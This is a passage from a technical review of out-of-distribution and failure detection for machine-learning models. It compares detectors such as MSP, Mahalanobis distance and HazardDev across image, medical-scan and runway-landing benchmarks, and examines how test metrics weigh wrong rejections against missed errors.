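Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They paired each of three training datasets with nine sets of OOD inputs: three with new classes, three with covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. They tested two network designs, for a total of 54 combinations. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels. Even when the OOD inputs came from new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ID inputs. Under covariate shift and adversarial attacks,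 it missed a larger share and also rejected many inputs that the network classified correctly.

In a comparison of six real detectors, the ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of the networks' errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs. A developer who chose a detector by its OOD results could therefore overlook the one that catches the most errors.

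The definition also suggests fitting detectors without the training pictures that the model misclassifies. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class in feature space, so they stretched the boxes. Leaving out such pictures raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 combinations.

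### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

If OOD detection is to stand in for failure detection, the shifts that are easiest to detect should also be the most harmful. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CURE-OOD* with CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Their models predict how long a patient will go without a particular event, such as death or the cancer's return. For each of four scanner settings (pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current), the researchers trained models on scans from one range of values and tested them on 100 patients from the same range and 100 from another. Four outcomes and four settings gave 16 combinations of task and shift. Hospitals change such settings over the years, but the benchmark compares two groups of scans that are not ordered in time.

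Zhao and colleagues measured harm by the fall in the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order of risk, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The C-index fell in all 16 combinations, by 0.001 to 0.299. Energy and several other detectors built for classifiers often had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to score the unfamiliar scans as more typical than the familiar ones. A survival model's outputs describe risk over time, so a large value does not indicate confidence in a class.

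The best detector on average was HazardDev, which Zhao and colleagues designed as a simple baseline for survival models. A patient's hazard h(tᵢ) is the predicted risk of the event in time interval i if it has not happened before. HazardDev adds up its differences from the average hazard h̄(tᵢ) in the training data:

HazardDev(x) = Σᵢ [h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ)]

Higher values count as more unusual. Four of the 16 combinations show how loosely detection and harm were related:

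| Predicted outcome | Changed setting | HazardDev AUROC | Fall in C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returns in a distant part of the body | Exposure time | 0.65 | 0.299 |
| Death from any cause | Exposure time | 0.62 | 0.040 |
| Cancer returns in the nearby region | Slice thickness | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Death from any cause | Slice thickness | 0.54 | 0.001 |

The change in exposure time was about equally detectable for both outcomes, but it harmed one prediction over seven times as much as the other. The change in slice thickness was almost undetectable for both, yet it clearly harmed one of the predictions. Across all 16 combinations, HazardDev's AUROC and the fall in C-index had a Pearson correlation of 0.258 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.050.

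Sixteen points can't rule out a moderate relation. If they were independent, a true Pearson correlation between about −0.3 and 0.7 would be compatible with the result. The measurements of harm are also noisy, because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional return of the cancer, or about six in a typical test group of 100. HazardDev also has a weakness as a test of unfamiliarity. Its sum keeps the sign of each difference, so a patient with a high predicted risk scores as unusual even if the scan is ordinary. The study therefore doesn't support using detectability as a guide to harm, but it also doesn't establish that the two are unrelated.

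### Monitors for aircraft landing

Engineers have begun to apply model scope to systems that land an aircraft by camera. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a box around the runway in synthetic images and combined three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's operational design domain, the range for which it was designed. The second, which they call the OOD monitor, compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third, the out-of-model-scope monitor, draws boxes around the network's internal features, like Outside-the-Box, using only correct detections as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

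On 2,212 test images the network made a mistake in 20.2%. The table gives each result as a share of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about as many errors as the other two but rejected fewer than half as many correct results. The three monitors largely caught different errors, so together they found nearly half of all errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that rejection rate too high for safety-critical use.

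Adding blur, fog, noise and other corruptions at three levels of severity changed the results. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught the network's errors on only 4.7% of images and missed them on 76.9%. The out-of-model-scope monitor relies on the network's own features, which the noise had also disturbed. Under the strongest fog, however, the network was still right on 70.7% of images, yet the OOD monitor rejected 94.7% of all images. Which monitor did better therefore depended on whether the corruption affected the network as much as it affected the image.

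A monitor's target is separate from the evidence it uses. Guérin and colleagues define model scope by the model's errors and let a monitor use any signal to find them. Dario and colleagues also target the model's errors, but reserve the name "out-of-model-scope monitor" for methods that use the model's internal features or outputs. Under this definition, most standard scores, including MSP and Mahalanobis distance, count as out-of-model-scope monitors, although researchers developed many of them for OOD detection.

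Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) define "out of scope" differently in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They consider an input out of scope if the model's internal features lack the task-relevant content on which its predictions rely. Under this definition, the model can be right about an out-of-scope input and wrong about an in-scope one.

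Their network locates four key points of the runway in an image. They broke down its internal features into 512 recurring components, called atoms, and measured how often each atom was active in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They labeled the half with the steadiest rates across sources "contentful", because those atoms should respond to runways and markings, and the other half "stylistic", because those should respond to the look of a particular source. Contentful atoms accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance. A simple classifier then used 34 of the 512 atoms to decide whether an image was in scope, with an AUROC of 0.96.

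That test used image crops that contained the runway and crops in which all four runway corners were out of view. It shows that the atoms can be used to tell whether a runway is present, but the difference between presence and absence is much sharper than the change as a runway fades gradually into haze. Valentin and colleagues did not test whether the monitor finds wrong predictions. They also trained a second network from scratch. It relied on contentful atoms to almost the same extent (80%), but its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. Reliance on contentful atoms was therefore not enough to explain accuracy.

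### Retraining and missing labels

If correctness decides what to accept, the boundary moves whenever someone replaces or retrains the model. Replacing ResNet-50 with CLIP ViT-L/14 would switch at least half of the images in ImageNet-R from reject to accept. A benchmark then cannot ship with fixed lists of ID and OOD images, and two detectors tested on different models face different tasks. Averly and Chao see this dependence as an advantage, since a robust model should accept inputs that a weak one should reject. Engineers have to recalibrate most detectors after retraining anyway, because the scores come from the model.

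While the model stays the same, gradual covariate shift changes the share of inputs on each side of the boundary but does not move the boundary itself. Concept drift can move the boundary even without retraining.

Finding the boundary requires true labels. Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical" because nobody knows the right answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues reply that researchers have labelled test sets and can easily compare a model's predictions with them. This is enough to compare detectors, and a detector doesn't need the labels once it is in use. Test sets help less with unforeseen shifts, for which engineers have no labelled examples. Labels can also be doubtful when the shift is severe. Guérin and colleagues object to definitions of OOD by asking whether one heavily brightened CIFAR-10 picture still shows a dog. The same doubt affects their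 own definition, because Ω(x) has no clear value for that picture.

Many tasks also lack a sharp line between right and wrong. Dario and colleagues count a runway box as correct only if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least 0.7, while many applications use 0.5. Raising this threshold can therefore put an image outside the model's scope. In survival prediction, the C-index is calculated over pairs of patients, so it doesn't provide a z for a single scan. For such tasks, someone still has to choose a cut-off, but for error instead of blur.

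### Lucky guesses

A cat-and-dog classifier given a brown smear will label it correctly about half the time. Under the rule, the smear counts as an input to accept whenever the guess is correct. Anthony and colleagues warned of this kind of coincidence in the case of ink-covered moles.

Lucky guesses also limit the scores detectors can achieve. Suppose a classifier receives 50 clear pictures and gets them all right, and receives 50 smears and gets 25 right by chance. The detector should accept the clear pictures and the 25 lucky smears, and reject the other 25. An ideal smear detector would rank every clear picture above every smear, but it could not tell the lucky smears from the unlucky ones. Its AUROC would be (50 · 1 + 25 · 0.5)/75, or 0.83, even though it separates usable pictures from useless ones perfectly. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right only 0.1% of the time, so the problem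 mainly affects tasks with few possible answers, including many medical ones.

One remedy is to reject an input when the model's chance of being right on similar inputs falls below a threshold. The smears would then all be on the same side of the boundary. The chance declines gradually as a photograph becomes more blurred, so someone has to choose the threshold. That choice is easier to justify than a cut-off on blur because it can be based on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort it takes to ask a person.

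### Ordinary hard cases

The rule also rejects ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and a classifier may choose a label that fits the picture but differs from the official one. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain about these photographs than about other typical ones. Uncertainty scores separated the multi-object photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They conclude that uncertainty about which label is correct differs from uncertainty about whether an input comes from the training distribution, and that detectors such as MSP do not distinguish between the two.

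Supporters of the error-based rule accept that it mixes these cases. Averly and Chao argue that a mistake reveals either a limit of the model or a difficulty in the input, and that a person should step in for both. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold setting that adopts the rule, points out that even training data usually contain examples the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues consider it counterproductive to make a monitor accept such examples.

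Basing the boundary on the model's errors works well if the system only has to decide whether to act on a prediction, but it does not show why an input was rejected. The reason matters because an ambiguous photograph needs a second opinion, a faulty scanner needs repair, and an unknown class may need new training data. Calling all of them "out-of-distribution" hides these differences. "Failure detection" is a more accurate name for the rule because it does not imply that the rejected inputs are unusual. The rule can also miss a real change, such as a new scanner whose images the model handles well.

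## What do detectors respond to as the shift grows?

A detector can follow a boundary only if its score changes when inputs cross that boundary, whether the boundary depends on class or on the model's errors. Several studies have tested what makes scores change by comparing groups of inputs that differ in severity of shift, so "gradual" here refers to severity, not time.

### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

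Most tests of new-class detection change the appearance of the images along with the class. iNaturalist, for example, contains only plants and animals, so a detector can do well on it by reacting to the kind of image. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, the dataset of 637 hand-picked new classes described earlier, to reduce this problem. Its 31,807 images all come from ImageNet-21K, which has the same source and collection procedure as ImageNet-1K.

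ImageNet-OOD leaves out every ImageNet-1K class along with its broader and narrower terms, because a picture labelled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a training class. It also leaves out all living things, because the concept tree used to build it doesn't record, for instance, that cattle are herbivores. A final six-hour review removed mislabelled images. The dataset is therefore a clean test of new objects, but it contains no new animals or plants.

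To compare semantic and covariate shift at equal size, the researchers measured how far each image in ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of known classes) was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. They computed the distances with a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances and measured how well detectors separated each group from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

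AUROC rose with distance, more clearly for energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps large activations before scoring) than for MSP. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the artistic renditions better than the new classes. This result depends on the network used to measure distance, because two images equally far from the training data in that network's features may not be equally far in the classifier's. On real images in IS-OOD, most detectors responded more to semantic shift than to covariate shift, but that collection has few styles as different from the training data as those in ImageNet-R.

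For example, a ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich in a photograph with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored the picture as more typical than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After a simple zoom, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP scored the picture as more typical than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. The figure fell further for the other detectors, to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

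Yang and colleagues also tested seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They argue that nothing is in-distribution for an untrained network, so AUROC should be about 0.5 on every dataset. It was about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored severely blurred photographs as less typical than ordinary ones, and severely noisy photographs as more typical. Some of the response to blur and noise therefore comes from how the network processes pixels before training.

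This test is less conclusive for scores such as KNN, which compare an input with stored training images. Even random features can reflect that an image is blurrier than the stored ones, and a covariate shift detector should respond to this difference.

### Where Max-Logit's gain comes from

Yang and colleagues averaged the AUROC of nine detectors over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first two columns below show how well the detectors separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from new classes. OpenImage-O takes its new classes from a different photo collection. The third column uses the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R as the inputs to accept. The last column shows failure detection, in which detectors must reject misclassified ImageNet photographs as well as ImageNet-OOD images.

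| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | Failures, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.831 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.810 |
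| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.659 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.550 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 | 0.657 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beat MSP by 0.055 and ViM beat MSP by 0.043. On ImageNet-OOD, no method beat MSP by as much as 0.01, so much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes may have come from detecting differences between photo collections.

Every value in the third column is below 0.5, so the detectors usually rated a photograph of an unknown object as more typical than a rendition of a known one. This is a failure if the aim is to detect new classes, but it's easier to defend if the aim is to catch errors, because a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies almost two-thirds of ImageNet-R.

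MSP detected failures best, both here and when the test used corrupted photographs, renditions or sketches. Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit without applying softmax, scored 0.007 higher than MSP on new classes but 0.028 lower on failures. This seems odd at first, because detectors should reject ImageNet-OOD in both tests.

The explanation lies in the ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Let a be its accuracy on ordinary photographs, and let A(correct, new) be the chance that a correctly classified photograph scores as more typical than one from a new class. A(wrong, new) is the same chance for a misclassified photograph. Then:

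AUROC for new classes = a · A(correct, new) + (1 − a) · A(wrong, new)

A detector can raise this total by giving higher scores to misclassified photographs, which is how Max-Logit gained its advantage. Compared with MSP, it ranked misclassified photographs higher, correctly classified photographs slightly lower, and the new classes almost the same. Failure detection should reject misclassified photographs, so ranking them higher lowers AUROC on that task.

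This can happen with a photograph of a lamp on a desk. If "lamp" and "desk" both have a logit of 15 and every other class has a logit near 0, MSP is only 50%, but the largest logit is as high as it might be for a picture of a lamp alone. If the official label is "desk" and the classifier picks "lamp", MSP's low score is a useful warning that Max-Logit doesn't give.

### Feature distance and label uncertainty

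Li and colleagues argue that the standard scores measure the wrong properties for detecting inputs from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to assign.

In one of their examples, a network learned to distinguish the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy. This task doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. The network's features for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Using the logits instead wouldn't recover the missing information, because the network computes them from the same features.

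#### The oracle test

To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learns from OOD features as well as ID ones. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and on the harder datasets even the oracle confused some OOD images with ID ones. They describe this error as irreducible for any feature-based method. This claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

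The error fell only slowly as models got larger. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, partly because it uses every feature, including those irrelevant to the shift. Li and colleagues recomputed it using only the 32 to 256 main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, choosing the number that worked best. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one network, the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on iNaturalist and on a dataset of textures, so an engineer who doesn't know what shift to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

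#### Confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Logit-based scores have two weaknesses. As described earlier, the model is often uncertain about ordinary photographs with several objects. It is also often confident about unfamiliar inputs. For example, the model's uncertainty barely distinguished pictures of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models, logit-based scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%.

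Li and colleagues found a similar problem in text. They used a BART language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that kept 95% of typical pairs, detectors based on uncertainty scores also accepted over 95% of pairs from SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the change is closer to covariate shift than to a new class, and it would be reasonable to accept the pairs that BART labels correctly.

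Two common remedies also have limits. One is to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a three-class experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. The other is to train an extra class for "anything else". A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as new but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

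#### What the argument implies for failure detection

Only part of this criticism applies to failure detection, where the detector should measure uncertainty about the label. A model is more likely to be wrong about a photograph of a lamp on a desk than about one of a lamp alone, so it is sensible to reject the ambiguous photographs that count against MSP in an OOD test.

The other part does apply, because a score computed from features that don't distinguish dogs from cats can't reveal that a model has confidently called a dog a cat. Li and colleagues' main experiments test whether detectors can identify where images came from, not whether predictions are right, so they don't measure how often MSP misses such errors. In the ImageNet-OOD results, which do measure failure detection, MSP was the best of nine methods but still misordered about 13% of pairs made up of one correct prediction and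 one failure.

### Red ink and black ink on skin lesions

A shift can become harder to detect as inputs look less like the training data. Anthony and colleagues found cases of this in the same study that described the effect of ink on diagnosis. When the classifier's task was to diagnose reddish skin lesions, Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for images with red ink than for images with black ink, although black is further from the colour of the lesions.

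They call this the "Invisible Gorilla Effect", after a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Their study covered 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, and most methods did worse when an artefact's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relies on.

Two experiments suggest that colour caused the difference. In one, the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs but kept their texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black reduced the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938. Changing charts of other colours to the average lesion colour raised it from 0.954 to 0.961.

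The second experiment used chest X-rays and a classifier for enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Small bright squares were easier to detect than small dark ones, and AUROC fell by about 6% from the brightest to the darkest. When the researchers trained new classifiers on X-rays in which they had darkened the heart, dark squares were easier to detect, and AUROC fell by about 4% from the darkest to the brightest.

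The size of the effect in real images is less certain. Only 22 images contained red ink and no other colour of ink, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. For Mahalanobis distance, the effect also disappeared at some layers of the network. The main results use the best settings for each type of artefact, which a hospital could not know before encountering that type.

#### Directions with high variance

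The average drop for differently coloured artefacts was 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods based on the model's output or second-to-last layer. Anthony and colleagues suggest that this is because colour changes mostly move the features in directions that already vary widely in the training data. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to movement in those directions.

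Suppose the training features have a variance of 36 in one direction and 1 in another. Moving an input 6 units in the first direction adds 6²/36 = 1 to its squared distance, while moving it 2 units in the second adds 2²/1 = 4, so the smaller movement makes the input look more unusual. If black ink mainly moves inputs in the first direction and red ink in the second, black ink can change the features more and still be harder to detect.

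To test this, the researchers split the training features into their main directions of variation and measured how well each direction separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colour. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This supports the explanation, but the correlation is moderate.

#### How well the remedies worked

The first remedy was to vary brightness, contrast and saturation at random during training. Mild variation raised KNN's AUROC for dissimilar ink from 0.701 to 0.773 but reduced ASH's from 0.730 to 0.435. Strong variation reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

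The second remedy was to remove the five directions most sensitive to colour before computing the score. If the columns of U are these directions and F is a feature vector, the projected features are:

F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ) F

The researchers chose the directions using colour charts and tested them on ink.

| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Red ink, projected | Other ink, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
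| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| FeatureNorm | 0.751 | 0.529 | 0.753 | 0.745 |
| NAN | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.610 |

Projection almost closed the gap for the first three methods, mainly by improving detection of the other colours. For XOOD-M, it made detection worse in both cases. Removing ten directions instead of five reduced the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for red ink to 0.537.

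The proposed explanation doesn't fully account for why projection works. If the problem were only that Mahalanobis distance gives these directions too little weight, giving them no weight at all should not help. The directions may also contain variation between ordinary images that hides the ink, or the ink may make images look more typical along them. Projection requires examples of artefacts in several colours, so it is unclear how well it would work for an unforeseen change unrelated to colour.

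### Small covariate shifts

Researchers have only recently begun to test systematically how detectors handle barely visible covariate shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Two were near shifts, ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs of the same classes) and GenImage (AI-generated pictures of those classes), and two were far shifts, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

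For each dataset, the table gives the distance between its average features and those of ordinary ImageNet photographs, at a middle layer and the last layer of a vision transformer. It also gives the AUROC of four detectors. Two are standard, DiffPath uses a diffusion model, and DisCoPatch trains on both original and altered images.

| Dataset | Distance, middle layer | Distance, last layer | MSP | ViM | DiffPath | DisCoPatch |
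|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.624 | 0.906 |
| GenImage | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.592 | 0.560 | 0.526 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.037 | 0.344 | 0.670 | 0.871 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.065 to 0.074 | 0.215 to 0.383 | 0.747 | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.777 |

On ImageNet-V2, all 14 standard detectors had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a standard ResNet-50 classifies most of ImageNet-V2 correctly, and a detector that rejected these images as new would mostly discard correct predictions. The low AUROC matters more to someone who wants to detect a change in the source of the images.

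Distance from the original photographs only loosely predicted how easily a dataset was detected. At the middle layer, ImageNet-C was further away than ImageNet-R, yet ViM detected ImageNet-R much more easily. ViM uses features near the end of the network, where ImageNet-R was further away than ImageNet-C at every severity except the highest.

The choice of layer also determines whether the distance grows with severity. At the last layer, it rose steadily from 0.215 at level 1 of ImageNet-C to 0.383 at level 5. At the middle layer, it fell from 0.071 at level 1 to 0.065 at level 2, and was 0.074 at level 5.

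DisCoPatch's results show that the images do contain evidence of the near shifts. Gabetni and colleagues' method, S-PUNA, finds such evidence without labelled examples of the shift. It starts with a set of typical images and an unlabelled pool of typical and shifted ones. It labels the pool images nearest to the typical set as typical and the furthest as shifted, then repeatedly adds images to whichever group they are closer to. It stops when the variation in the shifted group's features becomes less evenly spread across directions, which suggests that typical images have begun to enter the group. It then trains a small classifier on these labels.

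S-PUNA had an average AUROC of 0.979 on the two near shifts, but its task is easier than a standard detector's because its pool already contains the shift it has to find. In the main tests, half of the pool was shifted. When only 5% was shifted, average AUROC over all four datasets fell from 0.982 to 0.916. S-PUNA also transferred unevenly to other shifts. After training on ImageNet-C, its AUROC on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.628.

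On a smaller version of ImageNet-V2, S-PUNA reached an AUROC of 1.00. Content alone is unlikely to perfectly separate two sets of ordinary photographs of the same classes, so the method may have detected traces of how the researchers prepared the files.

### Generative detectors

A classifier can learn to ignore blur and noise, but a generative model has to learn what images look like in general, so it might retain information about both. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) argued this for sensor faults and changes in lighting. It also noted that networks that compress an image tend to discard fine detail, and that resizing an image can alter that detail too.

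Its method, CovariateFlow, uses the split into low and high frequencies described earlier. It estimates log p(x_H | x_L), which measures how plausible the fine detail x_H is given the broad layout x_L. It computes this with a normalizing flow, a model that converts data into a simple distribution through reversible steps. CovariateFlow combines this value with a measure of typicality.

More recent evidence on generative detectors in general is less encouraging. Li and colleagues show that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector. Suppose typical inputs follow N(0,1) and shifted inputs follow N(2,1). A density model with the correct mean of 0 rejects inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean at a very large negative number rates higher inputs as less typical across the relevant range. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best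 possible here, because the shift happens to be upward.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real features. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with a cruder one. The model fit the training data less well at each step, but it got better at detecting OOD images. They also found that a modern diffusion model could fail badly when they used its training loss as the score.

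In the comparison by Gabetni and colleagues, three generative or diffusion-based methods had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.63 on ImageNet-V2, slightly better than the standard detectors. On ImageNet-R, their AUROCs were 0.63 to 0.72, well below ViM's 0.87.

A diffusion method was the only one of the 40 methods Anthony and colleagues tested whose AUROC did not fall for dissimilar colours on any of the three skin benchmarks. It adds noise to an image, reconstructs the original and measures the average squared error. It took about 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for Mahalanobis distance.

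### How architecture and training change the ranking

The best detector also depends on the classifier's architecture and training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained in several ways. They used CLIP features to group OOD datasets into near, mid and far. Some of these datasets contain new classes, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of covariate shift.

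Simple scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at finding misclassified inputs, with both convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers. For OOD inputs, the ranking of scores changed with distance from the training data. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near-OOD datasets, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive further away. With fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading methods measured how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an input.

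Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, in which the features of each class tend to gather tightly around their mean and the class means to spread out evenly as a classifier trains. Networks with similar degrees of collapse had similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores that compare an input with class means or class boundaries did better when collapse was stronger.

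The training recipe affects how well detectors perform, even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that no detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy up to that of the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that achieved higher accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images.

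To help engineers choose, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model that uses measurements of neural collapse to shortlist detectors for a new classifier, without any OOD data for that classifier. They trained the model on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best available one than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average gap by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on it, while an engineer would still have to pick one without knowing which shift will occur.

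## How do test protocols weigh keeping typical inputs against catching failures?

The ranking of detectors also depends on how the test weighs their mistakes. A detector can reject an input that the system would have handled correctly, or accept one that the system gets wrong. A stricter threshold causes more wrong rejections and fewer wrong acceptances, and every test protocol implicitly sets how many wrong rejections are acceptable to avoid one wrong acceptance.

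### An example with two detectors

Suppose a test contains 1,000 unshifted, 1,000 mildly shifted and 1,000 heavily shifted inputs, all from known classes. The classifier gets 900, 700 and 200 of them right, respectively.

Detector A responds only to the shift, rejecting 5%, 30% and 90% of the three groups whether or not the prediction is right. Detector B rejects 5% of correct predictions and 50% of wrong ones in every group, so it responds only to errors.

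| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted inputs rejected | 50 | 95 |
| Mildly shifted inputs rejected | 300 | 185 |
| Heavily shifted inputs rejected | 900 | 410 |
| Errors accepted, of 1,200 | 385 | 600 |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 77.0% |
| Selective risk | 22.0% | 26.0% |

If the detector should reject every shifted input, A is better, because it catches 60% of them and B catches only 29.8%. If it should accept every input from a known class, B is better, because it wrongly rejects 23% of the inputs, compared with 41.7% for A. If it should reject the classifier's errors, neither is better in every respect, because A has the lower selective risk but B accepts far more inputs.

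### Adding costs

To choose between them, let each accepted error cost cₑ and each rejection cost cᵣ, for instance the time a person needs to look at the input. The totals are:

cost of A = 385 cₑ + 1,250 cᵣ

cost of B = 600 cₑ + 690 cᵣ

A and B do equally well when 215 cₑ = 560 cᵣ, which means an error counts about 2.6 times as much as a rejection. B is better below that ratio, and A is better above it. Accepting everything is better than either if an error counts less than 1.15 times as much as a rejection, and rejecting everything is better than either if an error counts more than 4.55 times as much.

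The break-even also depends on the mix of inputs. A's advantage comes entirely from the heavily shifted group. On the mildly shifted group, B accepts fewer errors and rejects fewer inputs. With 100 heavily shifted inputs instead of 1,000, A would accept 313 errors and reject 440 inputs, while B would accept 240 and reject 321. B would then be better however accepted errors are weighted against rejected inputs. If the shift is gradual over time, the mix keeps changing, so the better detector may change too.

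These figures compare two detectors at one threshold each. A detector that measured severity perfectly and rejected only the heavily shifted group would have a coverage of 66.7% and a selective risk of 20.0%, both better than A's. The ideal rule is to reject an input when the chance that its prediction is wrong exceeds cᵣ/cₑ. If an error counts as much as three rejections, the cut-off is a 33% chance of error. Only the heavily shifted group, with an error rate of 80%, exceeds that.

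### FPR@95 and AUROC

Few published tests state how much worse one kind of error is than the other. FPR@95 measures the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to reject 5% of the inputs it should accept. The 5% is a convention, and it works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, 1,000 of which should go to a person for review, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 30%. The detector catches 700 of the 1,000 but also rejects 4,950 good inputs, so only about one in eight rejected inputs needs review.

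AUROC does not depend on the choice of 5% because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no engineer would use because they reject most typical inputs. Unlike selective risk, it also does not depend on how common failures are. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites earlier findings that a higher AUROC does not always go with higher average accuracy on accepted inputs across coverage levels.

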